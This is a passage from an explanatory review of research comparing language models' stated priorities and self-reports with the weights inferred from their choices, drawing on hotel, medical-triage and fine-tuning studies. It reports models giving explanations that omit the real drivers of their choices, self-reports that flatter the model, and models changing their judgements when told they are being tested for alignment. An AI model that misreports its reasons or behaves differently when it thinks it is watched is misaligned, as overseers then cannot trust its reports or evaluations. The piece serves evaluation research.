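The researchers took 314 cases from three settings in which the attribute an AI model said mattered most differed from the one estimated from its choices, and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the estimated driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the stated one changed it in 36.0%. Setting the attribute to "medium" for both options instead changed the choice in 59.6% and 30.6% of cases, respectively. This is good evidence that the choice model had identified a real influence on the choices, since it was fitted to other problems. The 36.0% may overstate the influence of the stated attribute, because two answers to the same problem, across arrangements and repeats, agreed on the choice only 73.3% of the time.

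But when the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the drug's packaging or the thickness of its label border, the models named that attribute in at most 0.3% of answers, so they were not naming attributes at random.

Another comparison helps show whether the models were reporting anything about their own decisions. In a fresh conversation, the same model scored how decisive each attribute difference was, without being asked to choose. The highest-scoring attribute matched the driver 61.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the reason the model gave with its choice. Having just made the decision did not visibly help the models explain it.

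### Exchange rates in dollars

Levels such as "low" and "high" have no units, so Freedman and Toni's weights can't give a rate like eight minutes per point. A rate can be calculated when the options have prices. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) asked twelve models to recommend one of five invented hotels and give a reason. They randomised each hotel's guest rating, number of reviews, date of the latest review, price, chain membership, eco-certification and place in the list, and whether its managers replied to reviews. In the main experiment, each model chose from 3,024 sets of hotels on behalf of a business traveller, a family on a budget or a couple who cared about sustainability.

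Their main measure is the average change in the probability of a recommendation. Raising the price from $129 to $249 a night lowered it by 30.0 percentage points, or about 0.25 points per dollar. Dividing another attribute's effect by 0.25 turns it into dollars:

| Change | Effect on recommendation (percentage points) | Worth per night |
|---|---|---|
| Guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 | $126 |
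| Eco-certification | +11.6 | $46 |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 | $33 |
| First in the list instead of a later place | about +3 | $12 |
| Managers reply to reviews | +0.1 | $0.50 |
| Chain instead of independent | −1.8 | −$7 |

These rates are averages over quite different trade-offs. The top rating was worth $153 a night when the models chose for the business traveller and $98 when they chose for the family. The rate also depends on the price range. The first $60 of the price increase lowered a hotel's probability of being chosen by 21.4 percentage points, and the second $60 lowered it by only 8.7, so eco-certification is worth about $33 at the rate for cheaper hotels and $80 at the rate for more expensive ones. Some of that difference arises because probabilities can't fall much further once a hotel is unlikely to be chosen. Even so, if a model reported "I treat eco-certification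 as worth $46", that figure would fit few of its actual choices.

For each model, Baig and colleagues then counted how often its reasons mentioned each attribute. They ranked the attributes by number of mentions and, separately, by effect on the model's choices. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across the models.

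Hint experiments would lead us to expect some of these mismatches. List position accounted for 4.1% of the total effect of all attributes but appeared in at most 0.7% of any model's reasons. Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points, nearly as large an effect as that of price. Brand showed the opposite mismatch, accounting for only 2.0% of the total effect even though one model mentioned it in 55% of its reasons.

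Baig and colleagues planned this comparison in advance but treat it as exploratory. The comparison counts mentions rather than stated weights, so it includes cases where a model mentions brand only to dismiss it. The 2.0% is an average over all the models, so it may understate how much brand mattered to the model that kept mentioning it. Two of the three researchers disclose that they work for a travel company.

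### Agreement that anyone could have predicted

A correlation of 0.85 doesn't establish that a model has good self-knowledge. Most people would guess that rating and price matter most in choosing a hotel, so a model could score well by stating that ordering without using any information about its own choices.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how often twelve models did things like abandoning a correct answer under pressure, across nine sets of evaluations, and asked the models to predict their own rates. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with their behaviour (0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave a correlation of 0.28, and the average of what *other* models said about themselves predicted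 a model's behaviour better still (0.35). Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. When given only the description, models put their own rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points below those of a generic agent.

That result may not carry over to trade-offs, because it concerned rates of behaviour rather than exchange rates, but the same control applies. A tester who finds that the delivery agent's stated rate of 8 matches its estimated rate should check whether other agents' stated rates fit its choices just as well. If they do, the agent's report is accurate but isn't evidence that the agent knows its own weights. This may not matter to a customer who only wants to predict the next delivery. It matters more if the agent has unusual weights, because a generic answer will then be wrong.

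### General principles and particular choices

Several studies compare choices with broader statements, such as a principle the model endorses. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions and several concrete cases for each, changing one detail at a time. They estimated how often a model favoured a principle across ten wordings of the general question, and how often it followed that principle in the concrete cases. The average difference between the two rates was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

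Some of these deviations are consistent with what the model stated. In one example, GPT said it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then had a self-driving car swerve into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two. Gu and colleagues count the last answer as a deviation, yet a model that requires at least three lives saved for each life lost would give all three answers. GPT's general statement covered only one ratio, much as the delivery agent's statement "I accepted a delay to cut the risk" implies only that its rate is above 5.

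Another example is better evidence of a false explanation. GPT played a person choosing between a very attractive partner and one with a higher income. It chose the attractive partner when playing Peter, but the higher earner when playing Kate, who had the same looks and salary as Peter. It explained Kate's choice by citing practical compatibility and never mentioned gender.

The question that asks for a model's stated weights sometimes contains different information from the question that asks it to choose. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson) found that eight models from 2024 or earlier all rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. When the models saw ten past predictions from each and had to bet on one, they bet on the algorithm more often, although the human was the better predictor in half the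 trials. In the task of predicting student performance, 69.9% of bets went to the algorithm. The trust question included no information about past performance, so a model could trust experts by default and bet on an algorithm after seeing its record without being inconsistent. This doesn't explain the bets on the algorithm when its record was plainly worse.

The permitted answers can matter as much as the questions. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They ranked each model's values once from direct comparisons ("stated") and once from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas ("revealed"), and correlated the rankings under three sets of rules:

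| Answers allowed when comparing values | Answers allowed in dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must pick one | Must pick one | Varies widely between models |
| May also say "depends" or "equal" | Must pick one | Much higher; for Llama-3.1-405B it rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 |
| May also say "depends" or "equal" | May also say "depends" or "equal" | Near zero or negative for many models |

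The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings. In the middle row, this removed comparisons in which a model had no firm view and would otherwise have picked a side more or less arbitrarily. In the bottom row, many models were neutral about most of the dilemmas, so too few choices remained to produce a stable ranking. The low correlations there are therefore weak evidence about whether the models' statements were true. Gu and colleagues had a similar problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they left out of their comparison because it gave neutral replies to 84% of the general questions.

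If someone asks the delivery agent whether safety matters more than speed, "it depends" can be the most accurate answer, because the choice depends on how many minutes and how much risk are involved. An agent with a rate of 8 will sometimes choose the safer route and sometimes the faster one, so a ranking of the two values can't describe its choices. Telling models their own stated rankings before the dilemmas did not reliably make their choices match those rankings, and it consistently made the match worse for Claude models.

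Economists would object to calling any of these hypothetical choices "revealed", because the model bears no consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made this criticism of Gu and colleagues and had twenty models perform the tasks they chose. The equivalent for a delivery agent is to estimate its weights from real dispatches, but then the tester can't control which routes the agent chooses between.

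### Weights that change with the setting

An estimated weight describes the agent only in conditions like those of the experiment. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had 20 models rate their willingness to start a war given five forecasts, each low or high. The probability of success had the largest effect for 17 models. Chupilkin then added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" to the prompt. Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3 on a 100-point scale, and civilian casualties now had the largest effect for 12 models.

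A model's statement that "civilian casualties matter most to me" could thus be right during an announced test and wrong outside it. The relative weight on casualties hardly rose on average. Casualties became the top factor mainly because the models gave less weight to success and to public support for the war. A tester who had asked only for the top factor would probably have concluded that the models were giving more weight to casualties.

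In the hotel experiment, the estimates barely moved between nine wordings of the prompt, and the ratios between effects stayed almost the same when the researchers turned off the randomness in the models' answers. But *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which also estimates what models would pay for features of a hotel room, found that information about the user could shift the estimates a great deal. Some of that is desirable, since an agent should spend a family's money differently from a company's. Shifts caused by software updates are less welcome. According to *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, one update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from products in the bottom row to products in the top row.

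Weights estimated from one kind of task can also fail to predict choices in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) measured how much weight language models gave to their own payoff, other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment. Estimates from standard economic questionnaires did not consistently predict the models' choices in three games where these aims conflicted. Models of behaviour fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. If this holds more widely, a tester should estimate the delivery agent's weights from delivery decisions rather than from a survey about risk.

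A stated weight and the choices it is compared with should come from the same prompt, model version and type of task. Otherwise, a mismatch may show only that the agent's priorities changed between the two.

### Rules that are not weighted sums

The logistic model will return weights even for an agent that doesn't trade time against risk. Suppose an agent refuses every route with a risk above 2% and otherwise takes the fastest. It takes route A when B's risk is 3% and switches to B at 2%, just as an agent with an exchange rate of 8 does. But if A's time rises to 60 minutes and B's risk is 3%, the agent with a rate of 8 takes B, which has the lower total (54 against 68), while the agent with the cut-off still takes A. A model fitted to the cut-off agent's choices would produce an exchange rate that depends mostly on which routes the tester happened to include. The agent's honest report, "I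 never accept more than 2%", would then appear to contradict the estimated weights.

Testers can look for this by fitting more flexible models and comparing their predictions on new choices. Freedman and Toni tried one that lets a two-level difference count for more or less than twice a one-level difference, and another that looks up each exact combination of differences. The share of choices predicted stayed between 80.4% and 80.6%, and the match with the named attribute stayed between 60.5% and 61.0%, so the simple weighted sum described the choices about as well as the other models. The lookup model had few examples of most combinations and relied on the weighted sum to fill the gaps, so it could have missed unusual rules. In the hotel study, however, a high rating helped a hotel more when it came from many reviews, an interaction that no single weight for rating can capture.

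Random slips cause a related problem. An agent that weighs time and risk carefully but picks at random in one case out of ten will sometimes take a route far worse on both. A plain logistic model treats such choices as nearly impossible for an agent with strong weights, so fitting the model to them shrinks the estimated weights. To address this, Abels and colleagues estimate preferences separately from slips, short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat earlier actions. The extra parameters make the model more realistic, but they also let more combinations of parameter values fit the same choices.

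If an agent picks route A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of weights can reproduce its choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines six indices of how well a model's forced choices fit the requirements of utility theory. It uses the probabilities the model assigns to each one-word answer, so it doesn't need to sample many answers. The model gives these answers without reasoning first, and an agent that reasons before it acts may behave differently.

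### Putting both weights on the same scale

Suppose the delivery agent has weights of −0.1 per minute and −0.8 per point, and it says, "Risk was 80% of my decision and time was 20%." Whether that is true depends on what the percentages refer to.

| Comparison | Contribution of time | Contribution of risk | Risk's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute against one point | 0.1 | 0.8 | 89% |
| Routes 10 minutes and 2 points apart | 1.0 | 1.6 | 62% |
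| Routes 40 minutes and 2 points apart | 4.0 | 1.6 | 29% |

The agent's weights are the same in every row. A percentage can therefore be checked only if the agent also says which differences the percentage refers to. The same applies to importance rankings like the hotel study's, where price would have counted for less if the hotels had ranged from $129 to $149.

Some evidence suggests that models mix these meanings up. Freedman and Toni asked for a score of how decisive each attribute *difference* was, so an attribute on which the options were equal should have scored zero. Three of the model settings nearly always gave zero. Three others gave such attributes a positive score about 88% of the time, averaging roughly 0.3, compared with 0.6 for attributes that did differ. These three settings seem to have partly scored how important the attribute is in general.

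Raw weights from different agents aren't directly comparable, because agents that choose more consistently get larger weights. The top-row bonus was 1.22 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but some of that gap could come from Claude choosing more predictably. Baig and colleagues report effects in percentage points and dollars for this reason.

Asking the agent for an exchange rate in natural units avoids most of these difficulties. "Eight minutes per point" doesn't depend on the range of routes or on how consistent the agent is, and the tester can compare it directly with the ratio of the estimated weights and its margin of error. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) uses a similar design. It asks models how bad they consider missing a real problem relative to raising a false alarm, and compares the answer with the ratio implied by their decisions.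 Those decisions also depend on how likely the models think the problem is, so the researchers had to ask for those estimates too.

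## Separating what an agent believes about a risk from how much it minds it

So far, the delivery agent has read each route's risk from a list. Many agents have to estimate the risk themselves. Their choices then depend on two unknowns: how much risk they expect the slower route to remove, and how many minutes they would give up to remove one point of risk.

Suppose two agents both choose a safer route that takes ten minutes longer. The first expects the route to cut the risk by 2 percentage points and values each point at 8 minutes, so the cut is worth 16 minutes to it. The second expects a 6-point cut and values each point at 2 minutes, so the cut is worth 12. Both can truthfully report that they accepted a delay to cut the risk, but the first values each point four times as highly. They also need different corrections. If the slower route cuts the risk by 2 points, an accurate forecast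 would make the second agent take the faster route, since the cut would be worth only 4 minutes to it. The first agent already has an accurate forecast, so its choice would stay the same.

Collecting more choices doesn't solve this. If a second agent always expects four times the risk cut that the first expects, but values each point at 2 minutes instead of 8, the two agents make the same choice on every pair of routes. Economists call this an identification problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several ways around it. Researchers can sometimes take a person's goals as known and infer the beliefs. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so researchers can infer from their serves what they believe about their chances. Researchers can also assume that the beliefs are correct and infer the goals. Neither assumption is safe for a language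 model, because its goals and beliefs are both in doubt.

A tester could also experiment by telling both delivery agents that the slower route removes exactly 2 points. Only the first would still accept the delay. This works if the agents believe the figure and keep the same exchange rate after hearing it, and it may take a lot of data. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated an agent choosing among uncertain options and found that its choices barely separated its beliefs from its values. Replacing some of those choices with ones whose probabilities are known makes the values recoverable in principle, but it narrowed the uncertainty about them by less than 1%. Helzner did not select the known-probability choices for how informative they were, so a better selection might narrow it further.

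### Fitting costs to a model's diagnoses

The most direct approach is to ask the model for its belief. Khurram Yamin and colleagues did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using four medical questions: whether a patient has structural heart disease, diabetes, a fever or, for crying infants, colic. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model reads a description of a patient and reports the probability that the patient has the condition.
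2. In a separate conversation, the model reads the same description and answers whether it can make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. If it answers that it can't, the case counts as a deferral. Otherwise the model has either diagnosed the condition or ruled it out.
3. The researchers find the costs that best explain the decisions, given the stated probabilities. There is one cost for a false positive (diagnosing a healthy patient), one for a false negative (missing the condition) and one for deferring.
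4. They ask the model for its own view of these costs, once for the condition in general and once for each of a sample of patients.

If *p* is the stated probability that the patient has the condition, the expected losses are

L(diagnose) = (1 − p) × c_FP, L(rule out) = p × c_FN, and L(defer) = c_defer.

Suppose a false positive has a loss of 1, a false negative 4 and a deferral 0.5. If the probability of the condition is 30%, the expected loss is 0.7 for diagnosing it, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so deferring is best. Ruling it out is best below 12.5%, and diagnosing it is best above 50%.

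The researchers fit the costs with a softmax formula, the version of the logistic choice model for more than two options:

Pr(a) = exp(−L(a)/β) / Σ_a′ exp(−L(a′)/β).

The sum runs over all three options, and β measures how random the choices are. As with the delivery agent's weights, the choices determine only ratios, because multiplying every cost and β by ten leaves every L/β unchanged. The researchers therefore set β to 1 and report c_FN/c_FP and c_defer/c_FP.

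They then check how often a model's decision has the lowest expected loss under the fitted costs and under the costs the model reported. Fitted costs matched 61% to 82% of decisions, while general self-reports matched 24% to 58%. Reports about particular patients did little better than general ones. All four models tended to report a higher cost of false negatives relative to false positives than their decisions implied. The last two columns of the table below exclude the diabetes cases, for reasons explained later.

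| Model | General self-report | Self-report per patient | Fitted costs | General self-report, no diabetes | Fitted costs, no diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% | 32% | 77% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% | 64% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 59% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 44% | 66% |

### How much of the gap is false reporting?

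The researchers appear to score the fitted costs on the same decisions they used to fit them, which gives the fitted costs an unfair advantage. This probably matters less than it sounds, because each fit has only three adjustable numbers, which leaves little room to overfit the data. The fit also maximises the probability of the choices rather than the number of exact matches, so a self-report can match more decisions than the fitted costs do, as Llama's general self-report did on both fever and colic.

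A model that nearly always defers is a bigger problem. On diabetes, the fitted costs matched 98.6% of decisions by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and its self-reported costs matched none. We would expect this if the model deferred almost every time but reported costs under which it should have decided. The rule "always defer" would then predict its behaviour as well as the fitted costs do, but we would learn almost nothing from it about how the model weighs the two kinds of error. If the stated probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and deferring costs 0.05, deferring has the lowest expected cost for every patient, whether a missed case costs the same as a false alarm or a hundred times as much.

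Without diabetes, the gap stays large for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1. It shrinks to 9 points for GPT-5 with high reasoning and disappears for Llama. The finding that self-reports describe decisions badly is therefore well supported for two of the four models.

Wording alone can produce very high rates of abstention. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave 12 versions of small open models short factual questions and a scoring rule under which answering had a better expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points, when it should have raised it. Someone who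 saw only the 91% rate might have concluded that these models really mind being wrong.

The question in step 4 also weakens the case for calling the self-reports false. It asks the model to help design a clinical support system and to say what the relative costs "should be". A model can advise setting a high cost for missed disease without claiming that its own answers follow that advice. The question also treats deferral as sending the patient for further testing, whereas in the decision prompt the model defers by answering that it can't decide, which may express doubt about the evidence and have little to do with the cost of tests. Asking "What costs did your decisions reflect?" would be a fairer test of self-knowledge. The existing result still matters to a hospital that asks a model about its priorities and assumes that its diagnoses will follow them.

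### Are the stated probabilities the ones behind the choice?

The fitted costs are only as accurate as the probabilities in step 1. Consider a model that can't defer and starts to diagnose patients once its stated probability reaches 20%. If it acts on that probability, the two errors have equal expected cost at 20%, so it must count a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. If the probability it actually acts on at that point is 40%, the ratio is only 1.5.

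*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* reports several checks of how much the cost ratios depend on the way the probabilities were measured. Adding random noise that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10% changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%. Averaging five reports of each probability changed the ratio by less than 2%. Asking for probabilities in a prompt that listed the costs gave broadly similar ratios for the GPT-5 models but noticeably different ones for Llama.

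These checks deal well with noise in a model's reported beliefs. They don't help when a model reports every probability too low, because the average of five low reports is also low.

An earlier study by the same group looked for signs that the stated probabilities are not the real ones. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, used the same models and medical questions, and applied two tests that don't require knowing the model's costs:

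- If the stated probability sums up everything the model has picked up about the patient's condition, its decision should carry no further information about whether the patient is really ill. The decision did carry extra information in all 16 combinations of model and medical question. Adding it to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the others.
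- As the stated probability rises, choices should shift towards the actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. Fifteen of the 16 combinations were consistent with this, though in six of them the evidence for a steady shift was weak. Llama on fever failed.

So the models sometimes have information that their stated probabilities don't convey, though the stronger models don't have much of it. Even a model that passes both tests may misreport its beliefs. For example, a model that halves every probability before reporting it would pass, since its reports still rank the patients correctly and lose no information. Yamin and colleagues prove that any agent that passes is indistinguishable from some roughly rational agent that does hold the stated beliefs. That second agent may mind the risk much more or much less than the real one does, which is the same problem we saw with the delivery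 agents. Measurements inside the model might help, since they don't depend on what it reports.

An agent's beliefs can also change when the stakes change. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models for probabilities from the evidence alone. They then showed the models the same evidence along with costs, and asked for a probability and a decision together. In one case, the model estimates whether a struggling student will drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so offering support is worthwhile at any probability above 9.1%.

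Without written reasoning, the models' stated probabilities moved by 16 to 24 percentage points once costs appeared, after allowing for random variation, and between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer. Written reasoning cut these contradictions to 5–8% for three of the larger models. Fine-tuning on worked examples reduced both problems, but the trained models still struggled when the costs came in an unfamiliar form, such as a bet or an insurance policy.

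A delivery agent's explanations would be hard to interpret if its estimate of a risk changed with the value of the parcel. Suppose the agent takes the slow route for an expensive parcel and reports that the risk was high. If its estimate rose because the parcel was expensive, the agent is citing a belief when the real reason was the cost of a loss. A tester can check for this by asking the agent to estimate the risk both with and without being told the parcel's value.

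### Supplying the probability

Because a model's beliefs are hard to measure, a tester might prefer to state the probability in the prompt and study only the costs. When *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* tried this, the fitted costs changed. The models deferred less, which raised the fitted cost of deferring. This happened even when the stated probability was the model's own earlier estimate, which added no information about the patient. Decisions also became much more consistent, and the fitted costs now matched 85% to 100% of them.

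The researchers tested whether their method could predict how much each model's decisions would improve when it was told the true probabilities. Predictions that assumed the model minded the risk as much as before had a slightly negative correlation with the actual improvement (−0.26). The correlation was 0.75 when the researchers re-estimated how much the model minded the risk after it was told the probabilities, but that estimate used the new decisions. They conclude that stating a probability changes a model's effective preferences as well as its information.

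Some of the drop in deferrals may also come from the sample answers in their prompts, since models often imitate examples. Each prompt ends with a sample answer to show the format. The sample reads "Can decide: No" in the ordinary decision prompt and "Can decide: Yes" in the prompts that supply a probability. Running all the prompts with the same sample answer would show how much of the drop comes from this difference.

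*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tests eight models that predict things like whether a guest will cancel a hotel booking, then either act on the prediction or escalate it to a human. The prompt first includes an accuracy figure, such as that a simple rule is right 91% of the time in similar cases. By varying this figure, the researchers find each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it escalates half of its decisions. They then remove the figure. If the model now escalates as often as it did when told 90%, they infer that it believes it is right about 90% of the time.

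The two quantities were largely independent. Mixtral 8x7B behaved as if it were right 97% of the time, far above the 75% to 80% that the models averaged, but its fitted threshold was above 100%, so it still escalated most decisions to a human. GPT-5-mini estimated its average accuracy almost perfectly (80% against a true 78%), but its threshold was 53%, so it would act on predictions little better than a coin toss. If both models escalated a case and explained that they "weren't confident enough", the same words would reflect very different standards.

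A tester could adapt this design to the delivery agent by estimating its exchange rate on routes with listed risks, then no longer listing the risks and inferring what the agent believes they are. But this inference assumes that listing a risk changes only what the agent believes about it, not how much the agent minds it, and the medical results give some reason to doubt that.

### Telling a model which costs to use

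An operator may tell an agent how to trade risk against delay. The agent can then repeat that instruction as its reason, and the check is whether its choices follow the instruction.

The four models in the medical study only partly followed such instructions. Their fitted costs usually moved towards the stated ones, but some stopped short, some overshot and a minority moved the wrong way. DeepSeek-R1's costs moved the wrong way most often, and those of GPT-5 with high reasoning most often ended up close to the stated ones. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that reasoning made a large difference. They told models that a wrong action costs four times as much as escalating, so a model should act only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. This instruction alone raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct choices between acting and escalating from 62% to just 64%, but adding extended thinking raised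 it to 79%. GPT-5-mini's share rose from 65% to 76% with the instruction alone and to 87% with more reasoning.

Newer models do better. In July 2026, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested six models at three reasoning settings each, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models read 1,248 versions of medical cases and decided whether to send the patient to an emergency department. They could not defer, which avoids the trouble with near-constant deferral. With two options, a model should refer the patient whenever

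p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, an agent should recommend a visit whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1 in 11. The researchers told models how bad one error was relative to the other, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, and estimated the ratio that each model's decisions implied. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned first followed the stated ratios closely over most of the range, as did GPT-5.4 with hardly any reasoning. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and the DeepSeek models without any barely responded to the ratios. Claude models always adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. A Claude model that reported "I treated a missed emergency as 100 times worse" would therefore be overstating the weight it gave to missed emergencies.

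Generally, 80% to 100% of decisions fitted the model's stated probabilities and a single cost ratio. When the prompt gave no ratio, the one implied by a model's decisions differed widely between models and changed with the amount of reasoning. Yamin and colleagues did not ask these models to describe their default costs, so it is unknown whether newer models report them more accurately.

The same study shows why it matters in practice to separate a model's risk estimates from how bad it considers each kind of error. An earlier evaluation had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of clear emergencies. The service reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, whose stated probabilities ranked patients by urgency very well. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that missed emergencies were five or ten times worse than unnecessary visits, the share of emergencies it referred rose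 by roughly 50%. They attribute much of the original failure to implicit priorities rather than poor medical judgement, but acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete. A model that had only become more cautious would normally make more unnecessary referrals, and these did not increase, so the model was probably also using its own estimates poorly by default.

### A test that doesn't need the agent's beliefs

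Testers can sometimes avoid the identification problem by choosing costs so extreme that no belief about the risk could justify one of the options. Suppose the operator tells the delivery agent that each minute of delay costs $10 and losing the parcel costs $50. A ten-minute delay then costs $100, more than losing the parcel would. An agent that accepts the delay "to cut the risk" is not applying the stated costs, even if it is certain that the faster route would lose the parcel.

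You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, ran a test of this kind on seven open models. The models could answer a multiple-choice question themselves or ask an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned 0, and waiting for the expert lost the model up to 1.5 points. At the highest penalty, even a correct expert answer scored −0.5, which is worse than answering wrongly without help. The models still asked the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases. In a wider comparison of 46 models from nine developers, 16 clearly asked more than half the time at that penalty.

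A model that asks under these conditions doesn't necessarily place a high value on help. You and colleagues also gave the seven models numerical problems that stated the probability of being right, the expert's accuracy and the cost. The models nearly always identified the larger of two numbers, but they picked the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. When the prompt gave the expected score of each action, they picked correctly 83.4% to 99.7% of the time. Much of their difficulty was therefore in combining the probability with the cost. Fitted costs can't distinguish such errors from an unusual preference, because the fitting procedure assumes that the agent calculates correctly apart from random slips.

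## Training known weights into a model and asking it to report them

When a model's report disagrees with the weights estimated from its choices, either the report or the estimate could be wrong. Even if they agree, the model may only be guessing what anyone would prefer. Researchers can reduce both problems by drawing weights at random, training a model on choices that follow them, and then asking the model how much it weighs each attribute. A random weight is as likely to favour a noisy flat as a quiet one, so common sense doesn't help the model guess it. The researchers also know which weights they tried to teach, although they still have to test the model on new choices to see how well it learned them.

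### A hundred choosers with random preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran this test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They made up 100 choosers, each with one kind of purchase to make. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height, and each chooser had five random weights between −100 and 100. The chooser took the option with the higher score,

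score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where each *x* is the option's value on one attribute, rescaled so that the attribute's full range has a length of 1. If Macbeth has a weight of −100 on ceiling height, he strongly prefers low ceilings.

The main experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned each model (trained the finished model further) on 5,000 choices, 50 for each chooser. The examples contained the options and the choice but never the weights.
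2. Each model made 50 new choices for each chooser, every one in a separate conversation. A logistic choice model estimated the weights behind them.
3. In ten more conversations per chooser, the model saw two options and had to reply with only the weight it was giving each attribute, without stating a choice. The researchers averaged the ten reports.

The separate conversations matter because a model that could see its earlier choices could work out the weights from them, as any outsider could.

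The estimated weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had largely learned the planted weights. Plunkett and colleagues then compared each model's reports with the weights it used, because a model that had learned slightly different weights should report those.

| Reports from | Kind of weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | Planted | 0.10 | −0.01 |
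| The model after training on choices | Planted | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The model after further training on accurate reports | Planted | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model after training on choices | Not planted | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model after further training on accurate reports | Not planted | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The top row is a control. Training might have left some of the model's ordinary preferences in place, such as a preference for high ceilings, which the model could have reported from general knowledge. If so, the original model's reports would also have matched the weights in use, but they barely did. The 95% intervals for the trained models (0.47 to 0.62 and 0.42 to 0.59) are far above the control's result. Training on choices alone therefore gave both models some ability to report the weights.

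### What a correlation of 0.5 is worth

At a correlation of 0.5, the reports account for about a quarter of the variation in the weights (0.5² = 0.25). But using a single report to guess a weight reduces the typical error by only 13%, because √(1 − 0.25) is about 0.87. At a correlation of 0.75, the error falls by 34%.

Suppose an agent reports that it gives one attribute a higher weight than another. If weights and reports roughly follow bell curves centred on zero, the chance that it has the order right is

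½ + arcsin(r) / π,

where *r* is the correlation. This gives 67% for a correlation of 0.5 and 77% for 0.75, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports, so a customer who asks once should probably expect slightly worse.

Part of the correlation also comes from getting the direction of each weight right, and the customer usually knows the directions already. With weights spread evenly between −100 and 100, a model that reported only direction, as 100 or −100, would score 0.87 if it got every direction right and 0.54 if it got 81% of them right. GPT-4o's reports may well have reflected the sizes of the weights too, but the correlation doesn't establish that, and an exchange rate depends on those sizes.

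Reported weights can correlate highly with the true weights and still imply a badly wrong exchange rate. Suppose the delivery agent's routes differ by up to 10 minutes and up to 10 percentage points of risk, and its weights are −10 on time and −80 on risk, which gives a rate of 8 minutes per point. If it reports every weight as 10 lower, the correlation is still perfect. But the reported weights are then −20 and −90, which imply a rate of 4.5 minutes per point. That is below the break-even rate of 5, so a reader would expect the agent to take route B when it actually takes A.

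However, fifty choices give only a rough estimate of five weights, and errors in the estimates lower the correlation. The correlation of 0.5 may therefore somewhat understate how accurate the reports are.

### Teaching models to report more accurately

In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models on correct reports for 50 of the choosers, tested them on the other 50, and then swapped the two groups. This raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. The "correct" answers were the planted weights, which match the weights in use at only 0.84 and 0.87, so a model that recited the planted weights perfectly would have scored no higher than that. The trained models came fairly close to this limit. (Hase and Potts also trained models to explain themselves better, but they rewarded explanations that helped a reader predict other answers.)

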